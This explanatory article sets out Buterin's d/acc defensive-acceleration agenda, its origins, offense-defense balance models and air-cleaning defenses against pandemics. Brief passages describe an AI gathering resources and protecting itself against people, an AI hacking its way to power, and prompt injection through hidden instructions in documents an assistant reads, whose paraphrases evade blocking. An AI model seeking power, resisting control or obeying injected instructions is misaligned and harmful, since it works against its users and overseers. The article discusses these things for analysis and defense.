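# The d/acc defensive acceleration agenda and the role it assigns to AI

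## What is d/acc and where did it come from?

d/acc is a program for steering technology that Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who created the Ethereum blockchain, set out in November 2023. The name is short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". Supporters want to speed up technologies that protect people, such as vaccines, air filters, secure software and tools for checking claims, and they want to do it without handing more power to a government, a company or any other central authority. Much of this needs no AI. Worry about AI nonetheless did a lot to prompt the program, and AI figures in it both as a danger and as a means of building the defenses sooner.

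### Origins in 2023

On 16 October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, a long statement of his faith in technology and markets (Andreessen, 2023). He called the two together a "techno-capital machine" that spirals upward without end. He argued that slowing AI would lead to deaths, and he called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". Under the heading "The Enemy", he listed "existential risk" (the danger of human extinction or some equally permanent disaster), "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" among the names for what he described as a campaign of demoralization against technology.

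Andreessen's list of "patron saints" included two pseudonymous accounts, @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, whose owners helped found effective accelerationism, or e/acc. The movement formed online in 2022, and its supporters want technological progress, including in AI, to go as fast as possible. Its founders grounded it in physics. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, from July 2022, starts from a theory that life arose because matter rearranges itself to extract energy from its surroundings. Supporters generally think the extinction risk from AI is negligible, and they expect free markets to handle any such risk better than regulators would.

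On 17 November, a month after the manifesto, OpenAI's board removed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. More than seven hundred employees signed a letter threatening to quit, and Altman was back within days, according to CJR. Commentators at the time, including Unchained, saw the fight as one between e/acc and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put much effort into catastrophic risks from AI. Later reporting suggests the dispute was less philosophical. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes an extract from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, says the directors came to distrust Altman and then failed to persuade the staff.

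Buterin replied on 27 November with *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023), which *Vitalik is the public intellectual the tech world needs right now* (Roberts, 2023) described as a 10,000-word response to Andreessen. Buterin conceded a good deal, pointing to a century of rising life expectancy and calling the costs of even a decade's delay incredibly high. But he disagreed with Andreessen about the direction technology should take. He argued that some technologies do good much more reliably than others, that some undo the harm others cause, and that the pursuit of profit alone will not select them.

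Buterin's evidence that people can choose which technologies to advance is mostly environmental. He argues in his 2023 essay that the ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and that solar panels improved because decades of concern about the climate moved engineers, companies and public money toward them. People did steer technology in both cases, but the harm built up over decades and gave them time to respond, which may not be true of AI.

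The other half of Buterin's argument came from the OpenAI affair. He sympathized with the purpose of the board, which was to check moves that might endanger the world, but he judged the structure "an abject failure" because a handful of unaccountable people had acted on secret information. He thought many plans for making AI safe had the same flaw of giving a small group extreme power and hoping for the best. He also ran nine polls on social media asking whether people would rather see one body monopolize advanced AI with a ten-year head start or see everyone wait ten years. Most respondents chose the wait in all nine, and by at least two to one in seven. The samples were small and presumably full of people who already follow Buterin, so the results are weak evidence of wider public opinion, but they do explain why he looked for an approach that needs no trusted guardian.

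d/acc draws on camps that were at odds with each other. Two days after Buterin's essay appeared, Nielsen (2023) remarked in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that it combines ideas "often thought to be in tension". Buterin himself presented d/acc to accelerationists as a more selective subspecies of e/acc, and to effective altruists as a rebranding of something they already had.

### What the "d" stands for

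Differential technology development is the idea of advancing risk-reducing technologies ahead of risk-increasing ones. *Differential technology development* (2022), an Oxford working paper, argues that efforts at responsible innovation usually try to shape one technology at a time. But technologies affect one another's risks, so the order in which they arrive matters. Low-emission energy, for example, reduces the damage from fossil fuels. Funders and governments can speed up defensive technologies, safety measures and safer substitutes, and delay technologies that add risk. To do this, someone must foresee a technology's effects and be able to change its timing. The paper concludes that both are sometimes possible, even when a harmful technology has already spread to some extent.

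The word "differential" in d/acc reflects this idea, and "defensive" means favoring technologies that make protecting people easier relative to attacking them. Buterin adopted the idea of slowing dangerous technology less fully. In a follow-up essay, *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) admitted that in 2023 he had offered no specific strategy for doing so "beyond vague appeals" not to build risky forms of superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field).

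Buterin added "decentralized" and "democratic." A decentralized defense works without a powerful central operator. An air filter, for example, protects a classroom whether or not the health ministry is competent. "Democratic" refers to who makes decisions, and includes tools that help large groups decide without relying on opaque leaders.

Buterin thinks these political aims and the defensive one support each other. His favorite example is Switzerland, where mountains made invasion hard and the cantons, or provinces, kept a great deal of power. Another is Zomia, the Asian highlands where stateless societies long held out against the kingdoms below. Where attack is easy, he expects a period of fighting and then rule by the strongest. Two selected examples cannot establish a general rule, and Buterin's own later wording contains a counterexample, since he says he does not mean defense "like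 the lords and castles of medieval feudalism". Castles were excellent defenses, but they helped local strongmen stay in charge. By his own account, then, easy defense is not enough to achieve the political aims, which also depend on who controls the defenses.

His second argument for the link comes from experience. Gitcoin, a funding platform in the Ethereum world, let users direct money to projects they liked. When some of it went to Twitter influencers, Buterin proposed also letting users pay to take money away from projects, and lots of people hated the idea. He concluded that communities are much worse at punishing together than at rewarding together, which is why they tend to leave punishment to a central board. Good defenses reduce the number of decisions about punishment. Faster vaccines give people less reason to go after those who spread a disease, and more secure computers give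 them less reason to invade everyone's privacy to catch hackers.

### Four kinds of defense, and a third axis

Buterin divides defensive technology into the world of atoms and the world of bits, and he divides the world of atoms by scale. Large-scale physical defense includes missile shields, but he considers resilient infrastructure more neglected. Broken supply chains would probably cause most deaths in a nuclear war, and satellite internet kept Ukraine connected under invasion. Small-scale physical defense covers biology, and perhaps nanotechnology later. It includes cleaner indoor air, early detection of outbreaks and vaccines that local facilities can make.

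Buterin classifies defense in the world of bits by how hard it is to agree, in principle, on who the attacker is. When this is easy, as when someone breaks into another person's crypto wallet, he calls the protection cyber defense. His examples include hardened operating systems and zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets a person prove, say, that they are a citizen of a country without revealing which citizen they are.

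Information defense is for cases where people disagree, such as a disputed claim in the news, so its tools have to draw on the judgment of many people. Community Notes, the fact-checking feature of the social network X (formerly Twitter), displays notes that users across the political spectrum approve, which often aren't the most popular notes. Buterin puts scam warnings between cyber defense and information defense, because what counts as a scam is more debatable than what counts as a hack but less debatable than most politics.

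Buterin also conceded that he was "shoehorning" a few things into the scheme. Pol.is, a tool that finds points of agreement between groups who otherwise disagree, does not protect anyone from an attacker. In his January 2025 essay, he accommodated it by adding another axis, running from "survive" to "thrive". Survival tools keep people safe, while thriving tools help them make use of that safety, and Buterin argues that the two share much of their science. Community Notes and pol.is work on very similar principles, though the first suits hostile settings and the second friendlier ones. Solar panels and batteries can power clean growth and also keep a town running when the grid fails. The added axis makes the program more attractive but less sharply defined, because once it includes research on aging and brain-computer interfaces, it is hard to think of a beneficial technology that it excludes.

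### Dropping one part at a time

Buterin's own test of whether the parts belong together is to remove them singly and look at what is left.

Without defense, d/acc is a decentralized version of e/acc. Buterin sees this among enthusiasts for "decentralized AI", and notes that some people call themselves d/acc while describing their focus as "OFFENSE". Spreading powerful technology widely may prevent a world dictatorship. But if attack is easier than defense, everyone lives with a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone offering protection and then keeping power permanently. Spreading technology also doesn't help if humans as a whole lose power to AIs.

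Without decentralization, safety has to come from control. In the extreme version, a thought experiment, everyone wears a "freedom tag" that continuously uploads video and sound for machines to interpret. Buterin objects that the danger often comes from the center, and he cites Covid as evidence. Government-funded research may have caused the pandemic (its origin is still disputed), the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne, and vaccine mandates provoked a lasting backlash. These examples are reasons not to trust a single authority, but they don't show that decentralized actors would have handled the pandemic better, and Buterin does not compare the two.

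The last variant keeps decentralized defense but gives up acceleration, which means slowing technology or shrinking the economy. Buterin objects that delay forgoes benefits that have historically been very large, and that restraint is unstable because whoever finds a deniable way to cheat pulls ahead. He grants that restraint has sometimes worked, as with limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, but says it cannot work forever. That claim is weaker than it sounds, because even a few decades of nuclear restraint were worth having. He seems to accept that temporary restraint can be worthwhile for AI, since the same essay proposes a way to cut the world's AI computing power for a year or two in an emergency.

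### Why AI gets separate treatment

Buterin had explained the reason for this exception in 2023. Most technologies that people once feared, from the printing press to the airplane, upset the social order but turned out well. He argued that AI belongs in a smaller class because it is a new type of mind that may overtake the human one. He compared it to the origin of life, the rise of multicellular organisms, humans surpassing monkeys, and possibly the Industrial Revolution.

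Two dangers follow, one of which is extinction. A nuclear war or an engineered plague would leave survivors somewhere, but a hostile superintelligence might not. Buterin relies on instrumental convergence, the argument that an AI with almost any goal would find it useful to gather resources and protect itself, and that people control resources it would want and pose a threat to it. He calls the argument speculative but thinks it has survived enough scrutiny to deserve some worry.

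The other danger is permanent tyranny, which could arise without a rogue AI. Rulers have always depended on subordinates, who get tired, look away or refuse to shoot. OpenAI was serving over a hundred million customers with several hundred staff, and Buterin feared that similar technology would let a political elite of 500 watch and command a whole country. This is why he cannot recommend simply entrusting AI to a responsible authority, as he might with a dangerous virus sample.

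His near-term answer is to build AI as tools and to hold off on highly autonomous agents, so four terms will matter from here on:

- A **narrow tool** does one kind of task. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins.
- A **general model** handles many kinds. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, called the latest frontier model on 3 December, is one.
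- An **agent** pursues a goal over many steps with little human input. A coding agent, for instance, can take a bug report, find the fault, write a repair and test it.
- **Open weights** means that a developer publishes a model's trained parameters, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Meta did this with Llama 3.

The terms overlap. A general model becomes an agent when software lets it act repeatedly toward a goal, and "open weights" describes who can obtain a model, regardless of what the model does.

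### Def/acc, and events to December 2026

A related program called def/acc soon followed at Entrepreneur First, a company that helps individuals found startups. Matt Clifford, who runs programs there and had helped the British government set up its AI Safety Institute, announced a group of founders devoted to "defensive acceleration" in *Introducing def/acc at EF* (Clifford, 2024). He quoted Buterin on the need to choose directions and wrote that society can "blunt the spear" by banning or regulating a technology, or "strengthen the shield" by building better defenses. Microsoft has used the def/acc name for the same program, and 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with roots in effective altruism, referred its podcast listeners to the program when it interviewed Buterin.

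The projects overlap heavily with Buterin's, and Clifford too asks how to preserve human agency. But their politics differ. Clifford does not mention decentralization, and he wants tools for governments to use against terrorists. He cites missile defense as worth having, while Buterin is uneasy about military technology because enthusiasm for it assumes that the strongest power will stay benevolent. Selling to a security ministry is consistent with def/acc, but a d/acc purist would first want to know what else the ministry could do with the product.

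The main events since the 2023 essay are these:

- **20 May 2024:** Clifford announces the def/acc program, to start in London that September.
- **14 November 2024:** Devcon, the Ethereum developers' conference, holds a d/acc day in Bangkok, which Buterin (2024), in *The d/acc Vision*, opens with a ten-minute talk. Devcon's *d/acc Discovery Day* page lists sessions on pandemics, public knowledge, brain technology and decentralized AI, and expands the name as "decentralized accelerationism", though it also names defensive technology among the day's main concerns.
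- **5 January 2025:** Buterin publishes the follow-up essay, partly to answer AI safety critics who think powerful AI will arrive before the defenses do.
- **19 November 2025:** Another d/acc day takes place in Buenos Aires, after a year in which, according to the organizers of d/acc Day (2025), Buterin hosted such days "across the world". Secure hardware and privacy take up most of the morning.
- **15 May 2026:** In an interview, Buterin, Dew and Pande (2026), in *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, discuss "sanctuary technology", a newer term for systems that provide safety without taking away individual freedom.
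- **28 November 2026:** Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, argues against a plan for safety-minded AI companies to race ahead of the rest.

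## What does it mean for a technology to favor defense?

d/acc assumes that some technologies help defenders more than attackers, and that people can tell in advance which ones do. Buterin's further claim, that easy defense also makes societies freer, rests mostly on history.

### The argument from mountains and seas

Buterin argues that when people can protect themselves easily, fewer of them die and societies waste less on conflict. A small or loosely governed society can also survive beside a stronger neighbor without needing a powerful ruler. Where attack is easy, such a society has to centralize or be conquered. Technology might give other societies the protection that mountains gave Switzerland and Zomia.

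Buterin sees the same pattern at sea, drawing on Sarah Paine, a historian who contrasts maritime powers with continental ones. He told 80,000 Hours that an island power such as the British Empire is more likely to value trade, democracy and openness to foreigners, while people on the Mongolian steppe had to conquer or submit. He thinks the ideal place is easy to trade with and hard to invade.

The British Empire is an odd example because Britain, protected from invasion by the sea, conquered a good part of the world. Any assessment of how much the English Channel contributed to free government has to include British rule in India. Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns was also surrounded by sea, but its rulers closed the country to most foreign trade and ran a rigid hereditary order for more than two centuries.

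An even closer parallel to d/acc comes from ancient China. Anders Sandberg, an Oxford researcher who co-wrote the 2022 working paper on differential technology development, describes it in his own chapter, also titled *Differential technology development*. The Mohists, a school of thinkers in the Warring States era, wanted a peaceful but authoritarian society. They spread knowledge of defensive warfare and helped cities under attack, hoping to make aggressive war impractical. Sandberg thinks this may be the earliest attempt to speed up some technologies to limit the harm from others.

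Other cases fit Buterin's theory better. On a common account, cannon made castles much easier to take, and the kings who could afford cannon then absorbed the local lords. But the lords' subjects had not been free either. The cases suggest that easy defense preserves the existing political order. This helps a free society with hostile neighbors, but it also helps a well-defended tyrant keep power over his subjects. Buterin partly allows for this, since he credits Swiss political skill as well as Swiss terrain.

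### Putting a number on it

Security scholars have long studied this idea as the offense-defense balance, meaning how costly or difficult it is to attack successfully compared with defending successfully. The political scientist Robert Jervis wrote the foundational article in 1978, on the security dilemma, in which a state that arms to protect itself frightens its neighbors into arming too. According to *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019), Jervis argued that the dilemma gets worse as attack gets easier, because states have more to fear from one another. He described the balance in two ways: how much spending on attack achieves relative to spending on defense, and how much a side gains from moving first.

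In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann (1998) define the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If the defender has spent $1 million and the attacker needs to spend $3 million to win, the balance is 3:1. They treat the advantage of striking first as a separate matter.

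The ratio is hard to use because it depends on what the attacker wants, what kind of conflict it is and who is fighting. For this reason, Garfinkel and Dafoe prefer in many contexts to speak of "an" offense-defense balance rather than "the" balance. Attacks also succeed to different degrees, since a cyberattack on a power grid might black out a street or a country. Analysts can also get different results depending on whether they measure investment in dollars, armored divisions or the welfare each side gives up. Some critics doubt that anyone can measure the balance at all. Glaser and Kaufmann reply that the critics exaggerate the difficulty, but more than twenty years later Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, was still asking whether there is a meaningful balance that substantially affects war.

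Even a real defensive advantage may go unnoticed, and it won't deter generals who don't recognize it. Historians often say that the European powers failed to see before 1914 how far machine guns and barbed wire had shifted the balance toward defense. The war that followed brought years of attrition.

AI has added to the confusion over definitions. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists uses of "offense-defense balance" that refer to the propensity to attack, the extent of damage, vulnerability to coercion and difficulty, and concludes that a single definition is probably neither feasible nor desirable. It also argues that people can want technology and policy that push further toward defense without knowing which side is ahead, a point that suits d/acc.

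That advice is sensible only if every push toward defense helps, and in at least one model it doesn't. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* considers two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a strong advantage, because a small army is then enough to keep the peace. When offense has a strong advantage, war is likely but tends to be quick and small. States do worst in between, where they need large armies to deter attack and the wars that do happen are large. In this model, a technology that moved the world from strong offense to the middle would make states worse off. This doesn't refute d/acc, because the model is about wars between states, and a quick, small war is a poor analogy for an engineered plague. But it does mean that partial progress toward defense may not bring partial benefits.

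### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

The 2022 working paper, by Jonas Sandbrink, Sandberg and three colleagues, avoids the problem of a single balance by asking how one technology affects the risk from another. The three kinds of protective technology that *Differential technology development* recommends work in different ways:

- **Safety technologies** modify the risky technology itself. Equipment that captures carbon at a fossil fuel plant is an example.
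- **Defensive technologies** leave the risky technology as it is and protect people from its effects, as a vaccine would against an engineered virus.
- **Substitutes** do the same job with less risk, as solar panels do for coal.

Most of d/acc is in the defensive group, but when Buterin advises building AI as tools and holding off on autonomous agents, he is proposing a substitute. This only works if the tools are good enough that people don't want the agents.

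Governments could ban dangerous technologies instead of trying to influence when they arrive, but none of the bans Sandberg reviews was completely effective. He starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conjecture that, as long as science and technology continue, people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could give them. In the cases he reviews, bans tend to work when the technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single authority decides. A 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons has largely held. Bans tend to fail when the technology is cheap, easy to hide and in demand, as the US government found when it tried to limit the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s.

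If a dangerous technology is coming anyway, the harm it does depends largely on which protections exist when it arrives. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long-range sea voyages, and he argues that the reverse order would have prevented the massive pandemics in the Americas. He also notes that some inventions, such as semaphore systems for long-distance messages, were known long before anyone invested in them. Funders can presumably change when such inventions are developed.

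These examples benefit from hindsight. Someone in 1450 would have had to foresee the voyages and the epidemics, and then develop immunology. Sandberg himself cites the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that people rarely understand a technology while it is still easy to influence. The working paper's modest conclusion about foresight and timing reappears unchanged in the peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024).

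Protecting one person can also shift harm onto others. *Thinking Out Loud*, a forum post about the working paper, gives the examples of SUVs, which shift danger onto people in smaller cars, and flood barriers, which increase erosion on neighboring land. Both make the buyer safer, so whether they favor defense depends on whether harm to others is included.

### When both sides get better tools

Changing the order in which offensive and defensive capabilities arrive is hardest when attackers and defenders use the same technology, as they often do with AI. Garfinkel and Dafoe asked what happens in such cases if both sides increase their investments together.

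Walls show why it isn't obvious whether a technology favors defense. An invader can go around a wall that covers half a border, so a wall along the whole border is much more than twice as useful. France did not extend the Maginot Line along its border with Belgium, apparently in part because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defense would have done better in the same war if both sides had had twice the resources.

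They found the same pattern in simple models of ground invasions and of software flaws. When investment is low, increasing it helps the attacker, who finds more gaps to exploit. Past some point, further increases help the defender, who starts to run out of gaps to close. They call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. It happens whenever attacks on a fully defended point fail, the defender can eventually defend every point fully, there are real gaps before then, and the attacker needs a gap to succeed.

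For software, suppose a system has N flaws. Attackers find A of them and defenders find D, and neither side's discoveries depend on the other's. Defenders have missed a fraction (N − D)/N of all the flaws, so on average they have missed that fraction of the ones the attackers found. The attackers can therefore use

A × (N − D)/N

flaws. If each side finds any given flaw with probability p, this comes to Np(1 − p).

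If attackers' and defenders' tools improve equally, the number of flaws open to attack can rise before it falls. Suppose there are 100 flaws, and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability p. At p = 0.1, attackers find 10 flaws and defenders have already found one of those, leaving 9 open to attack. At p = 0.5, attackers find 50 and defenders have already found 25 of those, leaving 25. At p = 0.9, attackers find 90 and defenders have already found 81 of those, leaving 9 again.

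Although the figure is 9 in both cases, improving the tool has different effects. At p = 0.1, another 81 flaws are undiscovered, and a slightly better tool will mostly help attackers. At p = 0.9, only one flaw is unknown to both sides, and further improvement helps defenders.

All of this assumes that a defender who finds a flaw fixes it before an attacker uses it. In practice someone has to write the repair, and then everyone who runs the software has to install it. Let q be the share of the defenders' discoveries that they fix in time. The number of flaws open to attack becomes 100p(1 − qp):

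| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | All fixed in time | 80% fixed in time | 50% fixed in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9.2 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 30 | 37.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 25.2 | 49.5 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 20 | 50 |

Slow patching does little harm when flaw-finding tools are weak, but the harm becomes very large as they improve. If defenders fix only half of the flaws they find in time, the number attackers can use keeps rising until the tools find every flaw, so better tools never start to favor defense. If defenders fix 80% in time, the number peaks and then falls, but returning it to its starting level would take a rate above 90%. In this example, a d/acc funder with a fixed budget might do better to pay for faster repairs than for a better flaw finder.

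The result changes again if the two sides aren't equally good at finding flaws. If attackers find a flaw with probability a, and defenders find it with probability d and fix every flaw they find in time, attackers can use 100a(1 − d) of the 100 flaws. With a = 0.9 and d = 0.1, that is 81 flaws. Defenders can fall this far behind even when excellent defensive AI exists, because an organization such as a local hospital may never install it. This is roughly the worry in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which applies Garfinkel and Dafoe's framework to organizations that are slow to adopt new defenses.

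The same formula also shows how a "differential" approach can help. Suppose defenders get the better tool first and reach 0.9 while attackers are still at 0.1. Only one flaw is then open. When attackers catch up, the number of open flaws rises to 9 but never reaches the peak of 25. However, someone has to keep the tool from attackers in the meantime, which is a difficulty for a program that distrusts gatekeepers.

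Garfinkel and Dafoe also suggest that automated tools may find the same flaws as one another more often than human experts do. This could help defenders, because the more the two sides' discoveries overlap, the fewer flaws are left for attackers. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore considered the short-term effect of automation ambiguous. Measurements of AI tools in real software have since begun to reduce this uncertainty.

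### Attack surfaces that keep growing

The model's good outcome depends on the number of flaws being fixed. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, work out what happens when it isn't. They study attacks on AI systems themselves, such as a document containing hidden instructions for the AI assistant reading it.

They first assume a finite list of possible attacks and repeated rounds of testing. They also assume that each unresolved attack has at least a fixed positive chance, ε, of being found in each round, that every repair works, and that later updates never undo it. The defender then eventually covers the whole list with probability 1. Testing for ln(N/δ)/ε rounds, rounded up, is enough to be at least 1 − δ sure of having covered all N attacks. With 100 attacks and a 10% chance of finding each one per round, 77 rounds give 95% confidence.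 With 10,000 attacks, 123 rounds give the same confidence.

If the list of attacks grows, as it does when developers let an AI model take in longer conversations or use more tools, the defender still gets to each attack eventually. But there may always be some attack the defender hasn't covered yet, and a persistent attacker needs only that one. The other assumptions can fail too. Blocking one malicious prompt may leave its paraphrases working, and further training can weaken protections a model already had.

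Majumdar and Chavan also model the choice between finding flaws before an attack and repairing quickly after one. In their numerical experiments, faster repair can shorten break-ins without making them any less likely. Faster repair is therefore useful against an attacker who is shutting down a factory, but much less so against one who needs only a minute to copy a database. These are theorems and simulations, so they cannot show how close any real system is to being safe. But they do show what to watch, which is whether defenders fix flaws faster than developers introduce new ones.

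### Dual use and timing

Most of these technologies are dual use, meaning they can both protect and harm. Buterin classes nuclear weapons, for example, as favoring offense and nuclear power stations as neutral, but he accepts that any sorting into offensive, defensive and neutral will be imperfect. He compares "defense" to "freedom", a word people find useful even though they disagree about whether taxes reduce or increase freedom. In 2025 he described the goal as tools that are "naturally more effective when used to build and to protect" than to destroy.

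An air filter passes that test easily, but an AI system that finds software flaws does not, because it does the same thing for attackers as for defenders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed review of the evidence, warns that work on defensive AI may also speed up offensive capabilities and shift the balance in unpredictable ways. It gives flaw-finding tools as an example, and treats how to steer the balance toward safety as an open question.

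For software, Buterin judges whether a technology favors defense by its eventual outcome. He asked 80,000 Hours listeners to imagine an open-source bug finder of unlimited ability. Attackers and developers both have it, but developers run it automatically before they publish any code, so attackers find nothing left to exploit. This is a good argument, and it classifies the situation in which the tool is used, since the tool itself is neutral. Defenders have the advantage because they see the code first and are allowed to change it. Where nobody is in that position, as with old software that no one maintains, the same tool favors the attacker.

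Rob Wiblin, who was interviewing Buterin, suggested that human bodies are in the same situation, because nobody can rewrite everyone's genes when a new pathogen appears, the way engineers can patch a machine. Buterin proposed putting protective machines between people and the world, and the two agreed that clean indoor air might be one such defense. Deciding whether a technology favors defense therefore requires considering who holds it and how quickly they can act on what they learn, and Buterin gives no general procedure for this.

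*Beyond Defensive Technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks whether engineers could build technologies that work only when used for defense. The idea is attractive for a narrow device, but anything broader requires someone or something to decide who the attacker is, and in most wars each side accuses the other.

A related difficulty is that, as Buterin says, a technology may play different roles at different time horizons. In the interview, he found it plausible that fully developed technology will be reasonably favorable to defenders, but he expected a rough transition, because rapid jumps in technology tempt people to try things that used to be impossible. The toy example has a similar rough period in the middle, when 25 flaws are open. Buterin doesn't say how to tell which side of the peak the world is on, and without knowing that, a funder can't tell whether giving everyone a better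 tool will help or hurt this year.

### Military technology

Buterin would rather leave weapons out of d/acc, even defensive ones. He grants that making every island impossible to attack might be good, and he is impressed that Ukraine, which barely has a navy, cheaply destroyed about a quarter of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. But he told 80,000 Hours that someone who starts building military technology because of Ukraine may find a year later that the war in the news is in Gaza, and feel quite differently about who is using the technology there. In 2025 he added that militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, because they are willing to do frightening things and governments tend to exempt them from safety rules.

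His caution also has technical grounds, because a defensive weapon can protect its target less well as both sides add more weapons. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that missile defense probably doesn't follow their usual pattern. Suppose each interceptor stops its target 80% of the time and every missile that gets through hits the ship. Ten missiles against ten interceptors produce two hits on average, and a hundred against a hundred produce twenty hits on the same ship. The defender could avoid this only by filling the air with interceptors, which would get in one another's way. Drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn, so Garfinkel and Dafoe think a defensive swarm might eventually saturate the space around a target, though they are far from certain.

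Missile shields can also weaken deterrence. *Thinking Out Loud* points out that the threat of mutual destruction creates a kind of safety by discouraging escalation. Neighbors of a country with a very good missile shield will notice that it has less reason to fear retaliation.

Still, leaving out armies weakens Buterin's argument considerably, because Switzerland, Zomia, the island powers and the steppe are all cases about armies. If d/acc excludes them, its historical evidence concerns a kind of defense it declines to build, and it needs other evidence that secure software or clean air will protect free government. The resilient infrastructure Buterin prefers helps people survive a war and may make conquest less rewarding, but it is not clear that it would have prevented an invasion of Switzerland.

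### Can strength in one field make up for weakness in another?

Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for early work on digital money, raised what may be the most serious objection. In the version 80,000 Hours presented to Buterin, AI will probably speed up research in every direction at once. If even one direction favors attackers strongly enough, that could cause human extinction, however good the defenses are elsewhere.

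Buterin replied that one field favoring offense isn't in itself a failure, because fields that favor defense can compensate. He thinks this has happened many times. Cannon made castles much less effective, yet it isn't clear that warfare as a whole favors attackers more today than it did a thousand years ago. He added that fixing computer security would eliminate all disaster scenarios in which an AI hacks its way to power.

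Whether he is right depends on whether an attacker must get past every defense or only one. Suppose three barriers stop 99%, 99% and 50% of attacks. If the attacker has to get through all of them, the attack succeeds about once in 20,000 tries, and the two strong barriers more than make up for the weak one. If each barrier guards a separate route and the attacker can try all three, the attack succeeds about half the time, and making the strong barriers perfect would hardly change that.

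Buterin's point about hacking belongs to the first case. A plotter who has to break into a laboratory's computers before making a pathogen has to get past both computer security and biological defenses. But someone who already has the equipment and the knowledge doesn't need to hack anything, and perfectly secure software won't slow the disease. Buterin's historical example has a similar weakness. Societies that lost castles and provinces recovered, so they had time for one development to offset another, but Dai is worried about a loss that nobody recovers from.

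Biology is the obvious candidate for the weak field. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that offense currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) explains why a lead in AI might not be enough to compensate. The best-funded developers can usually use stronger models to defend against people with weaker ones, but even a very capable protein predictor may not make it easy to find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker model. Once performance in a field approaches a ceiling, defenders may have little or no lead left, so safety depends on whether the capability itself favors offense.

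Buterin told 80,000 Hours that he was "totally open" to the possibility that, over the following decade, some specific sectors would turn out to need slowing down as well.

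## How would defense against pandemics and infrastructure failure work, and which parts use AI?

Buterin's plan for biology is to layer several defenses so that none has to work perfectly. He wants to clean indoor air the way 19th-century engineers beat cholera by cleaning the water supply. In January 2025 he imagined how an outbreak might go in 2042. In his scenario, prediction markets, where people bet on future events, put the chance of at least 10,000 cases at 60%. Filters in most buildings are already slowing the virus. Pocket testers beep when they detect it in the air, and 60% of people put on a mask when they hear the beep and stay home if they test positive. Instructions for a vaccine are due within weeks, and two months later the outbreak is over. AI appears mainly as a personal assistant that steers a user with an immune condition toward restaurants with clean air, so the outcome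 of the outbreak hardly depends on it.

### Cleaner indoor air

People with a respiratory infection breathe out particles that carry the virus, and the smallest can float for hours. Ventilation replaces the room's air with outdoor air, while filtration draws the air through dense fibers that catch the particles. Germicidal ultraviolet light damages the viruses inside the particles without removing the particles themselves. None of these methods uses AI, and all of them can work on a virus that nobody has identified yet.

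The Wells-Riley model, which researchers developed to assess the spread of measles, gives a rough idea of what clean air can do. The chance that someone in a room becomes infected is

P = 1 − e^(−Iqpt/Q)

where I is the number of infectious people, q the rate at which each gives off infectious doses, p the breathing rate, t the time spent in the room and Q the flow of clean air. Doubling Q halves the exponent. A risk of 9.5% then falls to 4.9%, but a risk of 86% falls only to 63%. The model also assumes that the air is well mixed, so it leaves out what happens when two people talk face to face.

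The benefit of air filtration has been hard to find in real buildings. *High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes* (Hay, Brierley and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned English care homes either to run portable filters in bedrooms and communal rooms or to carry on as usual. In the 91 homes that finished the trial, residents with filters had 0.99 respiratory infections per winter, compared with 1.04 for residents without them. After adjustment the ratio was 0.92, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.64 to 1.33. That interval rules out a halving of infections in these homes, but is compatible with a cut of a quarter or an increase.

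Staff reported that they kept the filters on, so disuse probably doesn't explain the result. The filters may have been too weak. On the quiet setting used in bedrooms, each delivered 60 cubic meters of clean air an hour, which is fewer than two air changes an hour in a 36-cubic-meter bedroom. Residents may also have caught most of their infections by touch or from carers leaning over them, which a filter across the room can't prevent. Hay and colleagues did not measure air quality, so they cannot tell which explanation is right. Under either one, stronger systems in schools or offices could still work better, although two earlier reviews they cite found no benefit from portable filters in private homes and offices.

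Ultraviolet light could in principle clean the air much more effectively than a quiet filter. Buterin is most interested in far-UVC, light with a wavelength of about 222 nanometers. According to *Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics*, it inactivates a wide variety of pathogens but barely penetrates living cells in the skin and eyes, so the lamps can shine directly into occupied rooms. Laboratory work suggests that it can clean a room's air as effectively as replacing the air dozens of times an hour.

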